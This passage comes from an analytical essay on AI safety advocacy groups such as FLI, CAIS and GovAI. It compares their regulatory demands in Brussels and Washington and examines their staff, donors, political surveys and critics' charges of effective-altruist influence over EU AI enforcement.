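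The senators' roadmap contained nothing close to the licence FLI requested. Judged by the test proposed earlier, which uses legislators' own drafts to estimate what they might pass, the request went much too far. A defender of the tactical view could call the licence an opening bid, but no bargaining was under way in which FLI could trade it for something smaller.

In February 2025 the new Trump administration asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. FLI's reply, sent in March, fits the tactical view better, at least at first sight. Its author, Van Beek, was FLI's chief government affairs officer and had spent 20 years working for the Republican senator John Thune. *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (Van Beek, 2025) opened with the need to "protect the presidency" from an out-of-control AI. It also suggested that the White House Faith Office help shape AI policy and called for AI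 systems free from ideological agendas. None of this appears in FLI's papers for the European Parliament. The reply also left out FLI's earlier proposals for model licences and independent audits.

But their replacements were no milder. Van Beek asked for a moratorium on developing systems that might escape human control, including any able to improve or copy themselves. He wanted every advanced system to have a compulsory off-switch that would halt it automatically if it behaved dangerously, and he wanted an eventual ban on models with superhuman powers of persuasion. The chips running the most dangerous models would need a licence renewed regularly by a signal from an authorised server, and would stop working without it. FLI was addressing a government that disliked regulation and had changed its arguments a great deal, but it was not asking for less state control.

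In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) supported both a mild law and a ban. On 3 October its head of US policy, Kleinman (2025), in *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation*, applauded SB 53 as "a landmark moment" but added that more work remained. On 22 October, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), FLI released its statement on superintelligence, AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The one-sentence statement, which Hardin (2026) gives in full in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and "strong public buy-in". FLI promoted both causes in one issue of its newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to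 Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.

Some signatories read the statement as milder than its wording suggests. Stuart Russell, who also signed several of the European letters, said it was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. Still, a prohibition that ends only when the science is settled and the public agrees is stricter than a licence, because a company can apply for a licence on its own.

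FLI may have been adapting to the public instead of to legislators. Its own poll, released with the statement, found that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, and a campaign can build on a popular demand that Congress ignores. Or FLI may have asked for a great deal to make laws like SB 53 look moderate. Either motive would explain why a group would make such strong demands in America, but would not be a reason to think that it was exaggerating in Brussels.

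FLI asked the EU for a conformity assessment in 2022 and a certificate in 2023, then asked Congress for a licence in 2024 and called for a global prohibition in 2025. In September 2026 Brakel, who had co-written the 2023 paper for Brussels and was by then FLI's director of policy, called for pressure on companies to limit their use of AI to improve AI. FLI kept asking for binding rules outside Europe, so it did not support the EU rules only because Brussels was already writing some.

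### The Center for AI Safety

CAIS has behaved much more as the tactical view predicts. In 2023, when OpenAI's Sam Altman told the Senate he favoured a licensing agency, CAIS supported licences in its submission to the Commerce Department. In 2024 its Action Fund backed audits and large penalties in California. But in 2025, in *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration’s AI Action Plan RFI*, the Action Fund asked the Trump administration for licences only on chips subject to export controls, and for stronger reporting by developers of the most advanced models. Much of the rest concerned competition with China, including faster chip production and the use of cyberattacks to deter hostile AI projects.

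The CAIS Action Fund's general programme, *Action Fund Policy Priorities*, supports whistleblower protection, know-your-customer reporting, a registry of advanced chips and chips that stop working in unauthorised countries. It does not call for model licensing, compulsory audits or a ban. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* described the Future of Life Institute's statement as signed by the broadest group ever to back an open letter on AI safety, but the fund's programme contains no similar proposal.

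Another remark in the newsletter is more direct evidence of adaptation. In July 2025, the Center for AI Safety wrote that the Code formalized some practices that parts of the AI safety community had advocated. It added that the leading companies would very likely comply, so getting similar legislation in the US "may no longer be a priority for AI safety". This reasoning relies on the Brussels effect, in which a European rule also binds American companies, leaving campaigners free to work on something else in America. Campaigners who reason this way choose their requests according to where they will do the most good, so a short list in Washington is weak evidence of what they would want if Washington were the only place making law.

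Tactics may not be the whole explanation. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who founded CAIS, published a strategy with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. The strategy rests on keeping advanced AI out of dangerous hands, deterring rivals and staying competitive, and the fund based its submission on it. If Hendrycks had come to see a race between states as the main danger, export controls would be his sincere first choice, and the licence of 2023 would be an idea he had given up. The fund's executive director, Varun Krovi, is a former congressional chief of staff who worked on the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip factories, according to CAIS Action Fund's *Action Fund Team*. His background may also matter, since someone with that experience might have written much the same list under any administration.

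The timing is consistent with all of these explanations, because CAIS changed its requests at about the time the presidency changed hands. The fund's Californian campaign and its federal submission were only about a year apart, but the 2024 election fell between them. The case that the change was tactical would be much stronger if the fund had kept asking for licences in a sympathetic state while asking Washington only for reports.

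### GovAI and the British evidence

GovAI's researchers publish studies and advise governments but rarely campaign, so what they ask for depends partly on what a government has asked them. In 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, invited comments on holding AI companies accountable. Thornton, Schuett and colleagues (2023) replied in *Response to the NTIA AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* that internal audits were necessary but not sufficient, because a company's interests don't always match the public's. They wanted external auditors to look for dangerous abilities, and they didn't think a company should have sole control over choosing the auditor, setting the scope or publishing the results. They said a bad result might in future be grounds for stopping a training run or a release.

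They also recognized that there were few qualified auditors, outsiders seldom got enough access to the models, and nobody had reliable tests. Google gave similar reasons that October for not making outside testing compulsory. GovAI instead concluded that governments should help create a profession of auditors.

The Code that one of the four, Markus Anderljung, later helped to draft requires outside testing but lets the company choose its evaluators. This seems weaker than the American submission, but the difference is as likely to come from the law as from any change in what he wanted. The Act limited what the drafters could write, and Anderljung was one of nine and was not there as GovAI's delegate.

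In Britain the only record is second-hand. The government chose to rely on existing regulators and guidance instead of a new AI law, and in February 2024 it told Parliament that GovAI was among the bodies that had welcomed this (Parallel Parliament, 2024). If that is accurate, GovAI favoured external audits in America but accepted a scheme without legal force at home. However, ministers have an interest in describing polite approval as endorsement, and a group can welcome a first step while hoping for more. Others did want more from Britain. *Simple summary of AI safety laws* includes a proposal that the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, evaluate every model before release and have the power to delay or block it, which would amount to licensing. Nothing ties that proposal to GovAI.

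### When the law explains the difference

A group can have good reasons to praise a state law and reject the same text as a federal one. A state law normally sets a minimum that Congress or other states can add to. But some federal proposals would override state laws, so whatever Congress passed would also be the maximum. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues against copying California's SB 53 nationally. California can fine a company that breaks its own framework, but the state has no systematic way to detect violations, so it must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

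The Future of Life Institute (FLI) applied the same logic to pre-emption. Kleinman welcomed SB 53 partly because the Senate had voted 99 to 1 that summer against stopping states from regulating AI. In *Head of US Policy on the White House AI Legislative Recommendations* (2026), FLI attacked the White House for trying again to stop them. FLI cared which other laws a federal law would abolish as well as what it contained, whereas someone committed only to a particular kind of rule, whichever government made it, would judge the law by its contents.

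Safety advocates disagree about whether to accept pre-emption of state laws in exchange for federal safety rules. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, a researcher who calls himself "an AI safety guy" argues for repairing the Obernolte–Trahan draft instead of rejecting it, although it would suspend state laws on model development. He openly describes the draft as a compromise in which one side accepted serious safety provisions and the other accepted pre-emption.

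Funding may also affect which requests are still heard. The Center for AI Policy, a small group in Washington, wrote model legislation under which private auditors would examine advanced AI and a government office could block a release if the audit didn't satisfy it. Few American groups asked Congress for anything so close to FLI's licence. The center's executive director, Green-Lowe, later wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that its usual donors had declined to keep funding it and that it would close within 30 days without new money, although he thought its work was going well. If donors prefer to fund groups with milder proposals, the requests still made in Washington will be milder than the ones advocates started with, even if no advocate has changed their mind.

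## Who the advocates are and where their money comes from

The claim that AI safety advocacy has libertarian roots depends on some advocates having taken their politics from the extropians or from someone the extropians influenced. If the advocates in Brussels had no such connection, there is little reason to find their support for a binding law surprising. Careers, donors and opinion surveys all give some evidence about this connection, and the donors have much more direct ties to the 1990s extropian circle than the staff do.

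### The staff

Mark Brakel was a diplomat before he joined FLI in May 2021. He had served at the Dutch embassy in Iraq and worked on Middle East policy in The Hague, according to the biographies he and Uuk posted for a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum. He had studied Arabic in Beirut, Damascus and Tunis, and philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford.

Risto Uuk fits the claim a little better. He had researched trustworthy AI for the European Commission and worked on a World Economic Forum project about AI and the economy. But he had also supported research on European AI policy at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that helps academics who study threats to human survival. In November 2022, Politico profiled FLI's Brussels office and reported that Uuk leaned towards effective altruism, as did Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who started FLI in 2014.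 Brakel and Claudia Prettner, FLI's EU representative, didn't call themselves effective altruists. Net.hr's *Milijarderi uvjereni da će umjetna inteligencija uništiti čovječanstvo* retells the Politico article at length.

The Standard's *Effective Altruism*, an explainer by the news agency AFP, traces the movement to the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. He argued in 1972 that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should make similar sacrifices for strangers abroad. In 2007 two financial professionals founded GiveWell, which compares charities, and in 2009 two Oxford philosophers began asking people to give a tenth of their income to fight poverty. The rationalists strongly influenced the movement's concern about AI.

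The extropians are connected to FLI's Brussels office through Yudkowsky, the rationalists, the effective altruists and one member of the office's team of three. At each step people could accept the argument about dangerous machines and ignore the economics that once came with it. Bostrom is a more direct link, since Politico listed him among FLI's outside advisers. The list also included the astronomer Martin Rees and the actors Morgan Freeman and Alan Alda, so FLI probably didn't get its view of market regulation from its advisers.

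The smaller groups also draw people from different backgrounds. Siméon Campos, who founded SaferAI, has written for the rationalist forum LessWrong, which makes him one of the European campaigners with clearer ties to that movement. His best-known post there, from October 2023, attacked the market-friendly safety policies that AI companies write for themselves as a poor imitation of risk management in other industries. Chloé Touzet, SaferAI's policy lead, previously wrote for the OECD about AI and disabled workers.

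The Future Society began at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government in 2014. Nicolas Moës, an economist who later led it, had worked at Bruegel, a Brussels economic policy think tank. Pour Demain has worked on biosecurity in Switzerland as well as on AI, a combination common among groups that worry about catastrophe.

The Talos fellowship is the most direct channel from effective altruism to Brussels. It trains graduates in AI policy and places them in think tanks and similar organisations. It started as the EU Tech Policy Fellowship under Training for Good, a charity that came out of an effective altruist incubator. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder associated with the movement, paid for it. Critics could reasonably cite the fellowship as evidence of a pipeline, but it also suggests that the movement does not distrust regulators, since it exists to put people into jobs writing and enforcing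 regulation.

### The donors

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which later drafted amendments to the AI Act. According to Fortune (2020), he was also a prominent donor to the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford, and gave money to MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Bostrom and Yudkowsky are the two best-known AI thinkers from the extropian circle. Elon Musk also funded Bostrom's institute and, shortly after FLI's founding, paid for what FLI's *Finances* page calls the first academic grant programme in AI safety.

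FLI's largest known gift came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. In its profile *Future of Life Institute*, InfluenceWatch, a usually critical American site that tracks advocacy groups' funding, values his 2021 donation at $665.8 million in cryptocurrency. FLI hired its first Brussels staff that year. It has kept part of the gift as an endowment, which it says protects its independence. In 2023 its income was only $624,714, including $600,000 from one individual, and Buterin's money covered most of the shortfall.

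A more recent figure comes from Germany, where organisations that lobby the federal parliament must register. According to the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), FLI received about €38.5 million in donations in 2025. All but €20,000 to €40,000 of it was an unrestricted gift from one donor, the Lightcone Foundation. FLI reported no public grants above €10,000. The entry has no information about who is behind the foundation. The shared word in their names is no evidence that it is connected to Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that runs LessWrong, since "light cone" is a physics term popular in these circles.

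The foundations that critics mention most often gave FLI far less than Buterin did. The EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* entry lists $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy and $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn does much of his giving. Together, these grants equal less than 0.4% of Buterin's gift. FLI depends heavily on a few rich people from the technology industry, but Open Philanthropy is not one of its main sources.

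Buterin's views matter here because donors can shape a group's politics. In a January 2025 essay, he proposed liability as the first way to regulate advanced AI. If liability proved too weak, he favoured a means of cutting the world's computing power sharply for a year or two. Six months earlier, FLI had asked American senators for both liability and licences. Buterin's proposals fit the libertarian-roots claim better than FLI's requests do. He had given the money without conditions, so FLI was free to ask for more state control than he did.

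The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says it doesn't accept donations from Big Tech. That rules out the simplest suspicion, that model makers pay FLI to write rules they can accept, but they could still influence it in other ways. On the *About us* page of its AI Act website, FLI says it "works closely with leading AI developers to prepare its policy positions". Google and Microsoft nevertheless lost several arguments to FLI in Brussels, according to Politico's 2022 profile.

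### What surveys show about their politics

In several surveys of people connected to AI safety, libertarians are most common in the communities closest to the extropians, but they are a minority even there.

In LessWrong's 2011 and 2014 reader surveys, most respondents chose liberal, socialist or social-democratic labels. In 2011, roughly a third of about 1,100 respondents chose "libertarian" from a short list of labels, nearly as many as chose "liberal". In 2014, libertarians were about a quarter of about 1,500 respondents, and social democrats had become the largest group. Both libertarian shares are high by the standards of most countries, so the stereotype of rationalists as libertarians has some basis.

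Effective altruists are further from the extropians, both historically and politically. In their 2019 community survey of about 2,500 people, around 72% placed themselves on the left or centre-left and about 3% on the right or centre-right. The rest were libertarians, centrists, or people who chose another answer or none. In 2024 AE Studio, an American software company that also does alignment research, surveyed more than 100 alignment researchers and about 250 effective altruists. The alignment researchers leaned left, and hardly any were conservative.

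The field could still be hostile to regulation, as a neighbouring group was in 2017. That year, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra surveyed more than 600 American technology founders and executives. These entrepreneurs wanted higher taxes on the rich and more help for the poor, and were liberal on social questions and trade, but they opposed government regulation of business, particularly of how companies hire and fire. The researchers found this combination rare among other wealthy Americans.

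Many of these entrepreneurs would presumably tick "centre-left" on a survey like the effective altruists', and so would someone who wants a licensing agency for AI. An effective altruist who works in software in San Francisco may be closer to the entrepreneurs than to the supporter of licensing. The surveys are therefore strong evidence against the idea that AI safety is full of self-described libertarians. They are much weaker evidence on whether its advocates have libertarian tendencies, because respondents didn't have to choose between a strict rule and a mild one. A better survey would include such a choice, for example whether an outside body should be able to block a model's release.

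None of these surveys samples the people who worked on the AI Act. The technology study covered Americans, the alignment survey covered researchers, and the other two covered anyone in a community who chose to answer. Policy staff in Brussels are too few to appear as a separate group in any of them. FLI had three people there in 2022, so a researcher could interview nearly all the relevant staff.

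### Whether the movements form one lineage

Gebru and Torres make the fullest case that today's advocates descend from the 1990s circle. They use the label "TESCREAL" for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page on the website of Gebru's institute, DAIR, uses the argument to explain how artificial general intelligence became a dominant goal in AI research. Their paper in the journal *First Monday* argues that the seven movements grew out of one another and that many of the same people belonged to several of them. The movements also share a vision of technology producing superior beings who spread through space, which Gebru and Torres trace back to the eugenics movement of the early twentieth century.

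On this account, the people racing to build superintelligence and the people warning against it belong to the same group. Both think superintelligence is coming and could bring about utopia, but they disagree about how carefully to proceed. The account places FLI firmly in this group. DAIR's page lists a news report about Buterin's gift under the heading "The Future of Life's $665 million TESCREAL donation".

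The writer Ozy Brennan grants that the label captures something in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, a reply published in the magazine *Asterisk*. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people who delay it are responsible for deaths. But both assume that human minds aren't unique and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, because a medieval peasant would notice the two parties' shared belief in elections and free speech more than their disagreements. A reader who doesn't know about transhumanism may miss the assumptions behind either man's argument.

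Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding all of them. Effective altruists often accept the arguments about dangerous AI without wanting to become posthuman. They also don't draw the conclusions Torres fears, such as sacrificing people now alive for a tiny gain in the odds of a glorious future, and many spread their donations across causes that help people today. Brennan thinks the real dispute is over facts. Whatever their philosophy, people will worry more about AI than about climate change only if they believe AI could kill everyone within 30 years.

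Brennan then attacks Torres's politics, including a call to slow or halt technological innovation. That complaint may be fair, but it has no bearing on how the movements developed from one another, and Brennan doesn't dispute most of that history. The two sides largely agree that the movements are connected but disagree about how much the connection explains.

The family of ideologies that Gebru and Torres describe explains very little about support for European regulation. It includes both Andreessen and Yudkowsky, so membership doesn't help predict someone's views on fines for model makers. Gebru and Torres also focus more on utopia and eugenics than on Hayek. Brennan defines extropianism by its hopes for outer space and posthuman minds, and leaves out the belief in spontaneous order that made the movement libertarian. If Gebru and Torres are right about the ancestry, they have shown only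 that AI safety has libertarian origins.

### The charge of network influence

Critics in Brussels have cared more about whether a small, well-funded network has steered European law towards its own preoccupations than about whether the advocates are libertarians.

Politico raised the question of the advocates' funding in a 2022 profile, published as the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and ruined the reputation of its founder Sam Bankman-Fried, then effective altruism's most famous donor. Gebru said that support from billionaires, including Musk, should already make people suspicious. She complained that the safety institutes' idea of safety had nothing to do with harm to marginalised groups, and that they wanted to make the whole conversation about preventing an AI apocalypse. Torres, who had once worked with FLI, said that nobody there seemed to consider a moratorium, and that raising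 such questions with an employee had led to a kind of ostracism. Torres's claim about the moratorium was either wrong or soon out of date, because four months later FLI published its open letter asking for a six-month pause on the most powerful models.

Officials who dealt with FLI were milder. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the centre-right MEP Axel Voss, told Politico that its people were "rather pragmatic" (in NEWS.am's English wording) and had legal and technical expertise. He thought they sometimes worried too much about technology but raised good points. Others feared that FLI would one day pull the debate towards far-fetched scenarios. At the time, FLI and the Romanian MEP Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members steering the Act through Parliament, were both pushing for a broader ban on AI that manipulates people.

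Brakel answered that FLI and effective altruism were two separate things. He said FLI's advocacy dealt with present problems, from biased software to autonomous weapons, and didn't spend much time imagining the world in 400 years. This was true of the papers FLI had sent to legislators, but it was a less complete account of FLI's motives. That January, when FLI's staff told effective altruists about its European priorities, they listed existential risk from AI first. FLI's public website about the Act instead lists "promote the beneficial development of artificial intelligence" first, while the second priority, on autonomous weapons, is worded the same in both places. The difference is some evidence that FLI played down its deeper concern in Brussels.

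AlgorithmWatch, the Berlin organisation that had defended the whole Act against delay in July 2025, made a more theoretical case two months later, against the way longtermists weigh risks. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) argues that under longtermism, even a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by all the generations that might otherwise live, outweighs any harm confined to the present. Rights and dignity can't be multiplied in this way, so they are always outweighed. Loi and colleagues accept that future people matter and that long-term risks deserve attention, but they object to a method that settles in advance which risks take priority.

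Critics also complain of an "encroachment of effective altruist ideas, personnel, and money" into politics and philanthropy, and name FLI and Open Philanthropy as influential organisations. Their example is from the US, where an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. One adviser in one office is thin evidence of control, especially as the Senate passed no AI safety law as a result. FLI's European papers of 2022 and 2023 don't include calculations about unborn generations, and a believer in human rights could weigh their arguments without them.

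The next spring, Kayser-Bril (2026), a colleague at AlgorithmWatch, went further and argued in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that talk of extinction had served the companies. Cigarette makers responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research, he writes, while AI executives announced that their products might end civilisation. In his account, this warning made discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggested that only the executives could control such machines. He notes that Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning in September 2023, praised the American companies' voluntary rules moments later, and within months was pushing to water down much of the Act.

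The order of events fits his theory, but it also fits others, since the French and German governments had domestic AI companies to protect. FLI, which had done more than almost anyone to spread the extinction warning, spent that autumn opposing the voluntary codes that von der Leyen's remarks seemed to favour. Even if companies did benefit from the fear of catastrophe, the advocates who shared that fear were working against them on the central question of whether the rules should be binding.

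The charge returned when the rules were about to become enforceable. In a comment piece published on 25 March, *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit had links to effective altruism, and that its agenda was gaining influence over which risks the regulator would put first. The rival agenda was a tradition of AI ethics based on human rights. How serious this is depends on the kind of links, since someone whose salary an effective altruist foundation paid last year is in a different position from someone who once went to a conference.

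Two facts about the unit are evidence to the contrary, though neither is conclusive. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Vice-President Virkkunen told Parliament that most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. She was answering a Polish MEP who had asked whether the EU had the skills to enforce the rules, not responding to Bertuzzi, and a cybersecurity engineer can also be an effective altruist. The unit's head, Matthieu Delescluse, is a career official with a doctorate in neuroscience who had worked on telecoms policy and roaming charges. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, citing Politico, reports that he has no direct experience in AI safety. But he took over only in January 2026. From mid-2024 until the end of 2025, while outside experts were writing the Code, the unit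 had no permanent head and was run by Lucilla Sioli, the director of the whole AI Office, so it may have relied more on its specialists.

The Commission's outside advisers have different backgrounds. Two people with careers in AI safety lead the Scientific Panel. The Advisory Forum, a separate body under the Act, elected its co-chairs in November 2026. According to Uuk, they are Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital-rights group, and Catarina Santos Nunes, an executive at a Portuguese analytics company.

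Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl interviewed insiders and read lobbying papers to find out who had influenced the Code. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* concludes that Big Tech had structural advantages from early in the drafting and won a much weaker text than was possible. This is compatible with Bertuzzi's worry. The companies kept the right to decide how much risk is acceptable, but the four compulsory risks are ones that AI safety advocates cared about, and large-scale discrimination, which digital-rights groups cared about, was dropped from the list. Industry may have had more say over how strict the Code was, and the safety network over which dangers it covered, in which case the rights groups lost on both.

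Critics in Washington accuse AI safety groups of wanting too much regulation. Forlini's *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026) describes the Trump administration's attacks on effective altruism for spreading fear of AI. David Sacks, an investor who advises the president, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the push for tougher rules, and a White House memo accused effective altruists of preferring to save "shrimp over families", according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, answered that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough" for people to misread them and that it should explain itself better. Others pointed out that it has no leader or spokesperson. A year earlier, Loi and colleagues had written that longtermism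 and effective altruism fitted well with the same administration's political activity.

All these critics assume some continuity between today's advocates and an older movement, or at least a network with common funders and ideas. Their arguments don't require the network's members to be libertarians, and Sacks's makes sense only if they aren't. Gebru, who thinks the network descends directly from the extropians, accused it in 2022 of caring about the wrong harms. She wanted the law to bind model makers at least as firmly as FLI wanted it to.
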